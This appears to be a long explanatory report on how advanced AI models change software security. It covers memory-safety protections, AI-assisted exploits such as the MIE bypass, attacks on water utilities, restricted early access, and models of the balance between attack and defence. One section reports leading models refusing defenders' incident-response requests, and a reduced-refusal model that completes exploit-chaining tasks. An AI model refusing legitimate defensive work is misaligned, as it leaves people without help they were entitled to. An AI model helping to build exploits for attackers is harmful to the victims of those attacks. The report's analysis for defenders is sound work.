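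Proofs also rest on assumptions about the hardware and about any code they don't cover. In 2017, Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three verified systems, mostly where verified code met unverified code. Proving that software is correct also doesn't prevent configuration errors, such as the wrong router setting in the AI Security Institute's Zero Energy network.

### Containing a memory error

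Some old C code will stay in use for decades, so defenders also need ways to make its flaws less useful to attackers. Sandboxes like Firefox's are one way, but Wallach points out that Chrome has security problems despite its sandbox.

Hardware can stop some memory errors as they happen. In CHERI, a processor design that began as a research project, every address carries the limits of the memory it may be used for. The address of the eight-byte password buffer would include the buffer's length, and the processor would block any attempt to write a ninth byte. CHERI requires new processors and usually some software changes.

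Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes MIE, a protection that is already on sale. The system gives each piece of memory a secret tag, and any address that refers to it must carry the same tag. Neighbouring pieces have different tags, so an overflow from one into the next fails. When the system reuses a piece of memory, it changes the tag, so old addresses stop working. A four-bit tag has only 16 possible values, but a wrong guess normally stops the program and leaves a record.

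MIE doesn't catch an overflow that stays inside a single piece of memory. If the programmer had stored the password buffer and the flag together in one record, both would have the same tag. Apple says such cases are rare. Its attack team tried to adapt earlier real attacks to get past MIE and could not get any of them to work.

In May 2026 the security firm Calif announced that it had got past MIE on a Mac with help from Mythos Preview. Its researchers found two flaws on 25 April and by 1 May had a working exploit that combined them to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the computer. Mythos Preview found the flaws quickly because they belonged to known types, but Calif says getting around MIE needed human experts.

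Calif took six days to get past MIE, a protection Apple had spent five years on. Still, MIE was meant to make attacks harder, and this one required several specialists and an attacker who could already run programs on the machine. A less skilled attacker with the same model might well have failed, but newer models may supply more of the expertise. Apple has fixed the flaws in macOS 26.6, according to Calif's *Apple MIE exploitation challenge*.

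Apple also keeps some sensitive functions, such as the camera's indicator light, in isolated compartments called Exclaves. *Exclave Exploitation and the Camera Indicator Lights* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the announcement of a forthcoming conference talk by the researcher Stefan Esser, who started with one flaw that worked on older devices. An AI agent then found more flaws until he could run his own code on the newest devices too, and he combined the flaws to move from one compartment to the next. The details are not yet public, but compartments evidently don't stop an attacker who can easily find a flaw in each.

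### Errors of logic and permission

The Rust compiler would not have caught the missing login check in the freight company's server. A memory-safe language prevents a program from misusing memory, but it can't determine who should be allowed to log in. Sandboxes and memory tags don't help much either, because the server is running its code as written.

Memory-safe languages do not prevent many serious flaws. The heavily attacked React2Shell flaw was in JavaScript code, and JavaScript is memory-safe. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a flaw in Private Cloud Compute, the heavily protected servers that run Apple's AI features. The flaw, which earned its finder $150,000, was a path traversal, in which an attacker can lead a program to a file outside the folder it should stay in. Wallach adds injection attacks, in which a program treats text from a user as a command.

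Language models are good at noticing logic errors, and the first zero-day exploit that Google believes criminals built with AI relied on one. As memory errors become rarer, attackers will probably exploit logic errors more often. Android's figures can't show whether this is happening, because memory errors would make up a shrinking share either way.

Programmers can still rule out some logic errors by design. For example, the function that opens a session could require a value that only the password check can produce. Code that skips the check would then fail to compile. Database tools offer similar protection against injection by keeping commands separate from the user's text. These designs work only for rules that somebody has thought of, and a programmer who puts the wrong people on the list of administrators will get no warning.

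### What to convert first

Most of these changes take years. Android needed about six years to bring memory errors below 20% of its vulnerabilities. Apple offers MIE only on devices with A19, M5 or later chips, so its benefits will spread as customers replace older devices. In December 2022, Wallach brought DARPA the idea of replacing C, and the TRACTOR teams started work 30 months later.

Attackers' tools have improved much faster. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. Between April and December, models progressed from the AI Security Institute's weakly defended company network to its hardest one.

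Translation no longer has to be the slow part. Sumner's translation of Bun took 11 days, and by June Anthropic was shipping the result inside its own coding tool. But Bun had excellent tests and a single owner who could decide to switch. A software maker without those advantages should start with a small part of its code.

The Chromium project, which develops the code behind Chrome, has a useful guideline called the Rule of 2. Code should have no more than two of these three properties:

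- It handles data from people the maker has no reason to trust.
- It is in a memory-unsafe language.
- It runs with high privileges.

Code with all three should come first. The maker can convert it to a safe language, or move it into a sandbox if conversion will take too long. Within that group, Wallach would start with parsers, which turn incoming data such as an image or a PDF into something the program can use. He says hand-written parsers arguably account for 80% of CVEs in C and C++, though he gives no source for the figure. Parsers are also fairly self-contained, which makes a converted version easier to test. Google has already replaced Chromium's parsers for PNG images, JSON data and web fonts with Rust versions.

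Firmware, the software built into devices, is another priority for Google because it has high privileges and many other protections don't work there. It is harder to translate because it controls hardware directly and some devices don't support Rust. New code should be written in a safe language wherever possible, so that it doesn't need to be translated later.

Under this approach, the maker of the freight company's server would first convert the code that reads network messages before users log in. It could convert a module that prints monthly reports for administrators later.

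Before converting code, the maker should check whether anyone still needs it. Deleting a feature takes much less work than translating it and also removes its logic errors. Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw, let attackers read secrets from the memory of servers that used the encryption software OpenSSL. The flaw was in a function for keeping idle connections alive, which was on by default even though most websites didn't need it. Servers running OpenSSL built without that function were not vulnerable.

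Customers sometimes depend on features the maker thought were unused, so the maker can first switch a feature off by default, see who turns it back on, and delete it in a later version if hardly anyone does. Without waiting for that, the freight company can switch off the optional features it doesn't use.

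## What happens to defenders without money, staff or access to the best AI?

Converting code, testing patches and watching for intruders all take skilled people, and many organisations have none. In a small firm, the person who looks after the computers may also do the accounts. Local governments compete for security staff with employers that pay far more. Water and power companies depend on operational technology, the computers that run pumps, valves and switches, and restarting these to install a patch can interrupt the service. A hospital may keep a scanner for 15 years, long after it has reached its end of life, meaning that the maker no longer fixes flaws in its software. Small firms, local governments and utilities may own such devices too.

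### The trailing edge

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, call organisations that invest little in security and change slowly "trailing-edge organizations". Large companies can fit this description. Equifax, an American credit reporting company, had a security department and regular audits. In March 2017 its staff patched a critical flaw within days but missed one old application, because the company relied on employees to remember what software they ran. Attackers got in through that application in May. Equifax took another 76 days to notice, and the attackers stole records on about 148 million Americans. Years earlier, an audit had recommended an accurate inventory and automatic patching.

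Murphy and Stone argue that most such organisations have been fairly safe only because attackers were scarce. Skilled people had to choose each target, break in and sort through what they stole. Many people with those skills could earn a good living legally, and the police sometimes caught those who turned to crime. Neglecting security was therefore often a reasonable gamble, and many companies took it. In a British government survey, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40% used two-factor authentication.

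AI weakens each of these limits. It can do much of the attacker's work and help beginners do the rest. It may also remove the habits and reused tools that investigators use to recognise a particular group.

AI helps defenders too, but Murphy and Stone expect much of that help to arrive late for the organisations that are furthest behind. Tools that review code work in much the same way for every company that uses the same programming language, but tools that list a company's machines or watch its network have to fit that company's own mix of systems, which takes money and staff. Companies that wait until after an attack will compete for the same few specialists, and modernising old systems can take years.

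Two of their premises have become less accurate since August 2025. They wrote that AI struggled to rework old code, but it is now much better at this. They also wrote that security was not limited by how quickly fixes could be produced, but many volunteer projects now can't keep up with the reports they receive.

### The water attacks of July 2026

Between 26 and 28 July 2026, several Minnesota towns reported problems at their water plants, according to OPB's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026). CISA later said attackers had targeted more than 100 internet-exposed water and wastewater systems in at least 12 states that month (SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms*). The attackers may not have broken into all of them.

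Most of the targets were programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that run pumps and valves. Paganini (2026), in *CISA Warns Water Utilities*, reports that many were connected directly to a cellular modem, with no firewall between them and the internet. The attackers changed the controllers' passwords and network addresses, so staff could no longer monitor or control the equipment. The FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) lists flooding and loss of pressure among the effects. Low pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. CISA said none of the attacks caused significant disruption, although its alert mentions boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation.

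The attacks fit part of Murphy and Stone's prediction. Somebody targeted many small towns at once, few of which would have been worth weeks of skilled work. The FBI and EPA also noticed that outside contractors had set up several victims' networks in similar ways, so a method that worked on one could work on the others.

The attacks are poor evidence about AI, however. The FBI and EPA don't mention AI, and an attacker hardly needs it to change the password on an exposed controller. The motive may not have been economic either. Jake Braun, a former White House cyber official, told NPR that the attacks appeared to be a warning from Iran.

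A case in Mexico gives better evidence of AI's role. Process Online's *Adversaries leveraging public AI tools to target OT systems* (2026) describes an attacker who compromised several government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026, using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models for core parts of the work. The industrial security firm Dragos found that the attacker also used AI to identify and target an operational technology system.

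*Sovereign by necessity?* concluded in August that AI-run campaigns had so far exploited unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services, all of which are common in poorly resourced organisations. These organisations are clearly easy targets, but it is harder to tell whether AI has already caused more attacks on them, partly because small victims rarely have anyone who can investigate how an intruder got in.

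### What works without a patch

Isolation would have stopped the July attacks. A utility can take its controllers off the public internet and make staff connect through a gateway that checks and records every connection. It can also set the controllers to accept commands only from listed machines. Some controllers have a physical key switch that blocks changes to their program when set to "run", and an attacker can't turn it remotely. Staff should check the program before they turn the switch to "run", because it would also lock in any changes an intruder had already made.

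A utility can isolate hacked equipment more easily if it can run that equipment by hand. In Plymouth, Minnesota, officials found compromised controllers at two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations. They disconnected the controllers from the cellular network and ran the equipment by hand until they had dealt with the breach. In Braham, a much smaller place, workers isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in 90 minutes. ASIS's *OT Experts Call For More Controls* reports that Braham's water tower usually holds two days' supply, so nobody lost water. A utility can restore a system this way only if it has the backup. WaterISAC's *CISA Issues Alert Urging Water and Wastewater Utilities to Protect OT* warns that the contractor who installed a controller should not hold the only copy of its program.

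A device can also lose its isolation without the owner noticing. CISA advises even well-run utilities to check for modems that a supplier or contractor has added.

Replacing a device is the lasting fix when it reaches the end of its life. The FBI and EPA recommend keeping a list of equipment that will lose support in the next 12 months and reviewing it every quarter with the people who buy replacements. Any device that has to stay in use longer should have extra protection and a firm removal date.

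**Managed services** let small organisations share specialists. Watching a network around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which requires at least five people. If each is paid $100,000 a year, a figure chosen for illustration, the team costs $500,000, more than a small firm can afford. If the same team can watch 100 customers, each pays $5,000 plus a share of the provider's other costs. The customers are also all exposed to the provider's mistakes, as the utilities with similar network set-ups were.

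**Software that the supplier updates** removes the customer's patching delay. If the freight company had used a remote-access service that the maker ran on its own servers, the maker could have installed the patch on 14 April, six days before the intruder arrived. Murphy and Stone advise checking a supplier's record of breaches and patching before signing a contract, because the customer has little influence afterwards. After Heartbleed, some customers of industrial equipment makers waited weeks for a fix, and others never got one because the maker had gone out of business.

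A small utility seems to have far fewer options than Bank of America. Faridi (2026), in *Bank Of America Engages Contractors To Address Software Weaknesses*, reports that the bank brought in 1,000 contractors during the second quarter of 2026. The bank feared it would be too slow to fix the vulnerabilities Mythos had found, according to CBINEWS's *美国银行为修补Mythos发现的漏洞，招募1000名合同工* (2026). Its CEO put the cost at over $200 million, which includes an unspecified amount for anti-money-laundering work.

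A town with one water operator can't hire even one such contractor for long, but it also doesn't have a bank's thousands of programs. A technician might need a few days to take a dozen controllers off the internet, and doing so would have protected the town better in July than a long list of newly discovered flaws.

### Giving defenders a head start

Organisations with more staff can use AI to find flaws in their own systems. The developers of the strongest models have tried to give some of them a head start by letting them search with a model that attackers can't yet match. This helps only with flaws that they find, fix and patch in time.

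Anthropic itself chose the first users of Mythos Preview. American Banker's *'Knock on wood'* reports that Project Glasswing began with 12 companies, including one bank, JPMorgan Chase. About 40 other organisations had access, according to The Star's *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026). Most of the named partners, such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, make software or run services that many others depend on. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic pledged $100 million in usage credits to partners and other qualifying customers, and published separate guidance for organisations without access.

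Defenders can apply to OpenAI's Daybreak programme to get fewer refusals. With an ordinary OpenAI model, a separate filter blocks some requests, and the model itself is trained to decline some. Daybreak Blue removes the filter, and OpenAI recommends it for everyday work such as reviewing code or investigating a break-in. Daybreak Red offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares three levels of access on advanced requests, such as combining several exploits or bypassing a login. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, the same model through Daybreak Blue 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%. Removing the filter alone, as Daybreak Blue does, therefore makes almost no difference for this kind of work. Much of GPT-5.6-Cyber's advantage is that it is allowed to carry out such requests, since GPT-5.6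 Sol did better on ExploitBench's standard setting.

Applicants have to prove who they are and make legal declarations about how they will use the model. OpenAI then monitors their use. Since 1 September 2026 it has required a hardware security key for every individual account. A criminal with a genuine security job could pass these checks, because they only establish who somebody is, but would then have to avoid the monitoring.

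### How long did the head start last?

Mythos Preview's head start began on 7 April 2026. When it ends depends on which skill is used to compare other models with it. The table uses two tests described earlier: The Last Ones (the AI Security Institute's small company network) and ExploitBench (41 browser flaws). The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards.

| Model | Who could use it, and when | Successful runs on the small network | Full control on ExploitBench |
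|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Selected organisations, 7 April | 3 of 10, later 6 of 10 | 18 flaws |
| GPT-5.5 | The public, about 23 April | 2 of 10 | 1 flaw |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The public, by 20 July | 7 of 10 | Not given |
| Kimi K3 | Anyone who downloads it, planned for 27 July | 1 of 10 | None |

On the small network, GPT-5.5 nearly matched Mythos Preview's first result after only 16 days, and the difference means little with ten runs each. GPT-5.5 was far behind at building browser exploits. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) is the source for GPT-5.5's date.

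GPT-5.6 Sol is a better match. The US government at first asked OpenAI to restrict the model's release, but on 20 July Fortune (2026) described that request as a thing of the past. The head start over public models was therefore at most about 104 days.

Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, matter more to a careful attacker because no company can monitor or withdraw them. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports a British and American assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. It was still much less capable than Mythos Preview, so the head start over open-weight models was longer than the 111 days from 7 April to 27 July.

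Kimi K3 performed slightly worse than GPT-5.5, which had come out 95 days earlier. If open-weight models stay about 95 days behind public ones, a match for GPT-5.6 Sol would have arrived around 23 October at the latest, 199 days after Mythos Preview. The real lag is probably somewhat longer, because Kimi K3 had not fully caught up with GPT-5.5. That suggests a head start of six or seven months, but this is a rough estimate based on a single comparison.

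### Is restricted access fair, and is it useful?

Early access favours organisations that already have the most resources. Suppliers of industrial systems were annoyed at being left out of Glasswing's first round of access, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026). One person told the outlet that the people who decided on access had not been thinking about industrial systems.

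Whole countries can lose access too. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone until 1 July. A hospital in an allied country that depended on the models would have lost them without any say in the decision.

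The usual argument for restricting early access to a model is that opening it to every defender also opens it to every attacker, and that a few large software makers can protect everyone else by fixing their products. This is a good argument for giving access to Microsoft or the Linux Foundation, but it applies less well to a water utility whose controllers come from a company without access. It also depends on small organisations installing the patches. If they don't, giving software makers early access can leave these organisations worse off, because attackers can learn about the flaws from the patches.

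Safety filters are a second problem, even for defenders with access to a strong model. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the leading models often refuse defenders' requests. Such refusals forced Hugging Face to switch models while investigating its July break-in. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models that refused as Claude Opus and Fable. Refusals did not hinder the attack itself, because OpenAI's attacking models were running with reduced safeguards.

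David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, used the case to argue against limiting American models. Fortune reports that he wrote, "The guardrails actually impaired defensive security." That is true of this investigation, but Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advised companies to prepare for incidents by choosing and testing a model that runs on their own machines, which also keeps stolen passwords and attack data inside the company.

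Less than a month later, OpenAI announced Daybreak Blue, which is another option, but only for a company that has applied before it needs help. A small firm probably won't have done either, so it would be better off asking its managed service provider whether the provider has a suitable model ready.

The most serious objection is that finding flaws early achieves little if maintainers are slow to fix them. By 2 November, nearly seven months after Glasswing began, maintainers had patched only 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. If the estimate above is right, the head start had ended by then or was about to end. Anthropic (2026) wrote in October that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

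Companies that fix their own code, such as Mozilla, made much better use of the time. For volunteer projects, it may help to send tested patches instead of more reports. In OpenAI's Patch the Planet, specialists check the AI's findings and prepare fixes. *Daybreak* reports that it had found 1,885 issues in 65 open-source projects and produced 661 patches, of which maintainers had accepted 458, or 69%. About two thirds of the issues still had no patch, and the figures don't show how serious the issues were.

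### Money for essential services

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI committed $1 billion to defenders with few resources, to be used over about six months. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) gives priority to water and electricity companies, state and local governments, small banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers, starting in the United States. The commitment consists of subsidised access to OpenAI's own models, with training and technical support, so it probably costs OpenAI less than $1 billion. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* says that applying doesn't guarantee funding or access.

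Credits can help a utility review its settings or understand a strange alarm, but the utility still needs money for firewalls and staff to visit pumping stations. OpenAI seems aware of this and is running a pilot to give an initial group of water and government staff guided training and practical help. Its partner is the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which supports thousands of American public bodies. More than 35 products and services from other companies also include OpenAI's models, so a small organisation could benefit from the models without learning to use them directly.

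Anthropic's Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, launched on 8 October, sends engineers as well as models to the defenders of industrial systems. It works with 11 partner companies, including CrowdStrike and Hitachi. *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a description of these systems as "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix". An engineer on site can at least find a forgotten modem. But on-site help is expensive, and small utilities will benefit only if that help reaches them or the contractors who set up their networks.

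### Duties for organisations and software makers

A company that loses its customers' data often bears only part of the harm, which weakens its incentive to protect the data, and subsidies do not change that. Murphy and Stone want governments to set a legal minimum for security and let people sue companies that lose their data because they failed to meet it. They concede that this would work less well for small organisations, which may not know the rules, and propose subsidised security audits for them.

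The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, puts duties on the makers of software and connected devices instead. That suits small customers, who can't write patches themselves. The Act's main duties start on two dates:

| Applies from | What makers must do |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Report a vulnerability that attackers are using within 24 hours of learning of it, give fuller details within 72 hours, and send a final report within 14 days of having a fix or workaround |
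| 11 December 2027 | Meet basic security requirements and fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period, normally at least five years |

The reports go to a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, not straight to the public. The reporting duty covers products already on the market, including old ones.

The support period must be at least five years, and it should be longer for products that customers can expect to use for longer, such as industrial controllers. At the time of sale, makers must also state the month and year support ends, so a hospital or utility can plan for a product's replacement before buying it.

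This duty generally covers only products that reach the market from December 2027, so it won't require patches for the old devices that small organisations already own. Medical devices have separate EU rules and fall outside the Act. Buyers outside the EU have no rights under the Act, but they can ask for the same end date in their contracts. A maker that has to patch a controller for its European customers also has little reason to withhold the patch from others.

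## Does AI favour attackers or defenders?

Restricted access, subsidies and legal duties are all attempts to help defenders. How much help defenders need depends partly on whether AI favours them or attackers.

### What the balance measures

In *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, Slayton (2017) defines the offence-defence balance as the benefit of attacking minus its cost, relative to the benefit of defending minus its cost. Slayton argues that this comparison only makes sense for a specific operation, with a specific goal, between specific opponents.

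The main example is Stuxnet, the program that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's uranium centrifuges. It probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran, and it delayed the nuclear programme by less than three months. To get precise physical effects, the attackers needed to know in detail how Iran's engineers controlled the pressure in the centrifuges, and spies had to gather that information on the ground. The people who attacked American water systems in July 2026 also targeted industrial controllers, but they only changed passwords and addresses. Because that goal was much simpler, the balance between attack and defence favoured them far more.

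The balance also depends on the attacker. A tool that gets into one company in a hundred is valuable to a criminal who will take money from anyone, but almost useless to a spy who needs one particular company's files. The balance changes over time too. The freight company was in much more danger on 20 April, when anyone could study the patch, than on 13 April, when few people knew of the flaw.

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) separates the question of who has the advantage from the question of how AI changes it. AI could help defenders more than attackers and still leave the attackers ahead.

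### When both sides search harder

Garfinkel and Dafoe argued in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019) that more investment on both sides can favour attackers at first and defenders later. They compared defence to building a wall along a border. Attackers can go around a wall that covers only half the border, so building the second half adds much more protection than building the first.

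Their model applies this to zero-days. A program has *N* flaws, of which the attacker finds *A* and the defender finds *D*. A flaw that both find is no use to the attacker, because the defender fixes it. If the two searches are independent, the attacker can expect to be left with

zero-days = *A* × (1 − *D*/*N*)

Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and both sides find the same number of them. In the last column, the only change is that the defender fixes just half of the flaws it finds.

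| Flaws each side finds | Left to the attacker if the defender fixes all it finds | Left if the defender fixes half |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 95 |
| 200 | 160 | 180 |
| 500 | 250 | 375 |
| 800 | 160 | 480 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 500 |

In the middle column, better tools help the attacker until each side finds half the flaws, and help the defender after that. The turning point stays at half even if the defender searches harder than the attacker.

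AI flaw-finding only partly fits this model because the searches are not independent. People using similar AI models keep reporting the same bugs to Linux. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that such overlap favours the defender. If both sides found exactly the same flaws, the attacker would have no zero-days. They therefore considered the short-term effect of automated flaw-finding ambiguous.

The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect automation to decisively favour defenders only if it lets them find most of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appear. Firefox and Linux had not clearly reached that point by November 2026.

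The weakest assumption is that finding a flaw is enough to remove it. In the last column, where the defender fixes only half of what it finds, every improvement in tools helps the attacker. By November, maintainers had patched just 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them, so many volunteer projects may never reach the defenders' phase unless they fix flaws faster. Mozilla, which fixes flaws quickly, has a much better chance of reaching it. Murphy and Stone add the more basic condition that companies have to invest in defence.

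### Flaws as a queue

*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) treats a system's open flaws as a queue. New flaws join at a rate λ. A flaw leaves when a defender patches it or an attacker first exploits it. Defenders patch at a fixed rate, while the rate of exploitation grows in proportion to the number of open flaws, because more open flaws give attackers more chances.

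The model represents AI as a number that multiplies some of these rates. In the example without AI, five flaws arrive per unit of time and defenders can patch 2.5.

| Case | New flaws | Patches | Exploits in the paper | New flaws minus patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 | 2.5 | 2.06 | 2.5 |
| AI multiplies all three rates by four | 20 | 10 | 8.24 | 10 |
| AI multiplies new flaws and attacks by four, but not patching | 20 | 2.5 | 13.23 | 17.5 |

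The paper's figures are slightly inconsistent. Once the queue has settled, flaws must leave it as fast as they arrive, so exploits should equal the last column. The pattern is the same either way. When everything speeds up fourfold, exploits also rise fourfold. When patching doesn't speed up, exploits rise more than sixfold by the paper's figures and sevenfold by the last column.

A fourfold speed-up of both attack and defence is less alarming than it looks, because the share of flaws that end in an exploit does not change. Attackers exploit four times as many flaws a month, but defenders also patch four times as many. Yun and colleagues write in their introduction that equal speed-ups can raise exploits more than proportionally, but their example shows a proportional rise.

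In the last case, the number of new flaws quadruples along with the attackers' speed, and the extra flaws produce the whole long-run increase in exploits. If only the attackers became four times faster and five flaws still arrived, exploits would stay at about 2.5, because attackers would reach each flaw sooner but have no more flaws to use.

That odd result follows from the assumption that attackers eventually exploit every flaw that nobody patches. Known attacks involve less than 2% of disclosed flaws, so most real flaws leave the queue without being exploited or stay in it for years. Faster attackers could well exploit more of these unused flaws. The model is therefore better at showing the harm from extra flaws than from faster attackers.

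### Flaws that attract a crowd

In the queue model, a flaw stops mattering after its first exploit. Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, instead count how many times attackers exploit each flaw before it is gone. Their model has five main rates:

- γ: new flaws appear.
- δ: defenders discover each flaw.
- μ: defenders can patch discovered flaws.
- λ: each active attacker draws in another, for instance by sharing the exploit.
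- θ: each attacker exploits the flaw and leaves.

The crowd around a flaw grows at the rate λ − θ. The expected number of exploits per flaw is finite only if this growth is slower than both discovery and spare patching capacity:

λ − θ < δ and λ − θ < μ − γ

An example shows why there is a threshold. Suppose the number of attackers using each undiscovered flaw triples every month, while half of the remaining flaws are discovered. After one month, half the flaws are left with three times as many attackers each, so the total number of attackers is 1.5 times what it was. After two months it is 2.25 times. The total keeps growing, and so does the average number of exploits. If the attackers per flaw only doubled each month and a third of the flaws remained, the total would shrink by a third each month and the average number of exploits would be finite.

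Defenders remove most flaws fairly soon, but the average is unbounded because a few stay open so long, and attract so many attackers, that they dominate it.

The paper's example starts below the threshold and then doubles the abilities of both sides. The last two rows of the table below apply the same formula to other ways of doubling.

| Case | Growth of the crowd | Discovery | Spare patching capacity | Exploits per flaw |
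|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 34 |
| The paper's doubling | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.20 | Unbounded |
| The same, but attackers also finish twice as fast | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.20 | About 7 |
| Every rate doubles, including new flaws | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 34 |

In the paper's version, AI doubles the rate at which attackers draw in others, from 0.4 to 0.8, but attackers still leave at a rate of 0.25. The difference between these rates more than triples. Defenders now patch flaws quickly enough, but they discover them only twice as fast as before, which is too slow.

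The result depends on holding the exploit rate fixed, which Cosandal and colleagues do to isolate the other effects. If AI also lets attackers finish twice as fast, they leave sooner and attract fewer others, and the number of exploits per flaw falls to about seven. This is implausible, because real attackers can reuse a working exploit on one victim after another. If every rate doubles, the number per flaw stays at 34, though twice as many flaws arrive. "Equal speed-ups" can therefore sharply raise, lower or not change the number of exploits per flaw, depending on which rates AI affects.

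Real crowds can't grow forever because the numbers of attackers and victims are limited. In a second version of the model, attackers gradually lose interest in a flaw, and the expected number of exploits stays finite. The more practical finding is that if defenders have a fixed budget for discovery and patching, exploits are lowest when the rate of discovery equals spare patching capacity.

### The arguments for each side

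Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, expect AI to help attackers more in the short term. An attacker can succeed with one flaw, while a defender has to deal with all of them. An attacker's agent can also check its own work, because an exploit either works or doesn't. A patch is harder to check, and it has to pass through maintainers, suppliers and customers before it protects anyone. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), an economic model of the contest, similarly argues that attackers can adapt at once to a new defence, while defenders have to consider compatibility and downtime.

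AI attackers don't have to be reliable if each attempt is cheap. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) adds that low costs make it worthwhile to attack obscure software that was never worth a specialist's time. Cosandal and colleagues cite a 2026 campaign in which an attacker used hundreds of AI agents against PaperCut, a program for managing printers. The attacker took control of the first real server in under four hours and compromised at least 440 servers in 48 countries.

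One flaw rarely gives an attacker everything he wants, so the argument that one success is enough is only partly right. The first update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that an attack usually takes several steps, each of which gives defenders a chance to detect it. Some of the other evidence is now out of date. In April 2025, Guo and colleagues found real uses of AI across the stages of an attack but no demonstrated effect on developing and installing fixes. AI now writes many patches, though installing them is still slow.

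Anthropic expects defenders to benefit more in the long run, though it says attackers could gain first if AI companies release models carelessly. Defenders can search their code before anyone else sees it, and a flaw they remove before release never becomes a zero-day or an n-day. They also know how their systems are supposed to work, which an outsider has to find out. A software maker can protect every customer with a single fix.

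The last advantage, that defenders write a patch only once, is limited because an attacker also writes an exploit only once and can use it on every customer who hasn't installed the patch. Searching for flaws before release avoids this problem, so it is the strongest reason to think AI favours defenders. However, it doesn't help old devices whose makers no longer fix them.

Anthropic's main precedent for optimism is fuzzing, which people once feared would help attackers but which is now a routine part of defence. Unlike fuzzers, however, language models can also build exploits, steal passwords and move through a network, so the comparison supports optimism about finding flaws more than about stopping intruders.

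*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) tested both roles in contests where AI agents attacked their opponents' systems while defending identical ones. Defenders patched a flaw in 54.3% of cases, while attackers got in 28.3% of the time. The defenders' rate fell to 23.9% when their systems also had to keep running, and to 15.2% when they also had to keep every attacker out. Neither of those lower rates differed significantly from the attackers'. The result shows that the winner can depend on whether a patch that breaks the service counts as a success. It doesn't prove that the roles are equal, because the samples were small and the models are now old.

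The *International AI Safety Report 2026* takes neither side and says the balance depends partly on decisions about access to models, research funding and standards. For example, a hospital or power company can't easily adopt an AI security tool without an accepted way to test its reliability, while a criminal can use whatever works. This position fits the evidence best so far, since the same model helped Mozilla fix hundreds of flaws in a month and left volunteer projects with a backlog. But using it to forecast the balance would also require predicting who will adopt the tools and how fast.

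### What would show a shift?

The number of flaws discovered is poor evidence of which side AI favours, because it rises whichever side is winning. An increase could mean that defenders are removing flaws before attackers find them, or that attackers have more patches to study. The number also depends on how many flaws people check and decide to publish.

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares 13 large organisations that had early access to Claude Mythos Preview with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's rules exclude. The organisations with access more than doubled their disclosures of flaws relative to the Chinese firms, and the number each found itself rose from about four a month to 32. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%, but the number exploited did not change.

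Mosk concludes that the model helped defenders find and fix flaws before attackers exploited them. That is plausible, but the falling share of disclosed flaws that were exploited is weak evidence for it. If a company discloses twice as many flaws and attackers exploit the same number, the share halves. A fall in the number exploited would be a clear win for defenders. There is stronger evidence that publishing many more flaws did not visibly increase attacks on them within the first few months.

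The extra searching may also have helped other companies. Outside researchers who had worked only on the 13 organisations' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese code. But part of the drop may be the continuation of an earlier trend.

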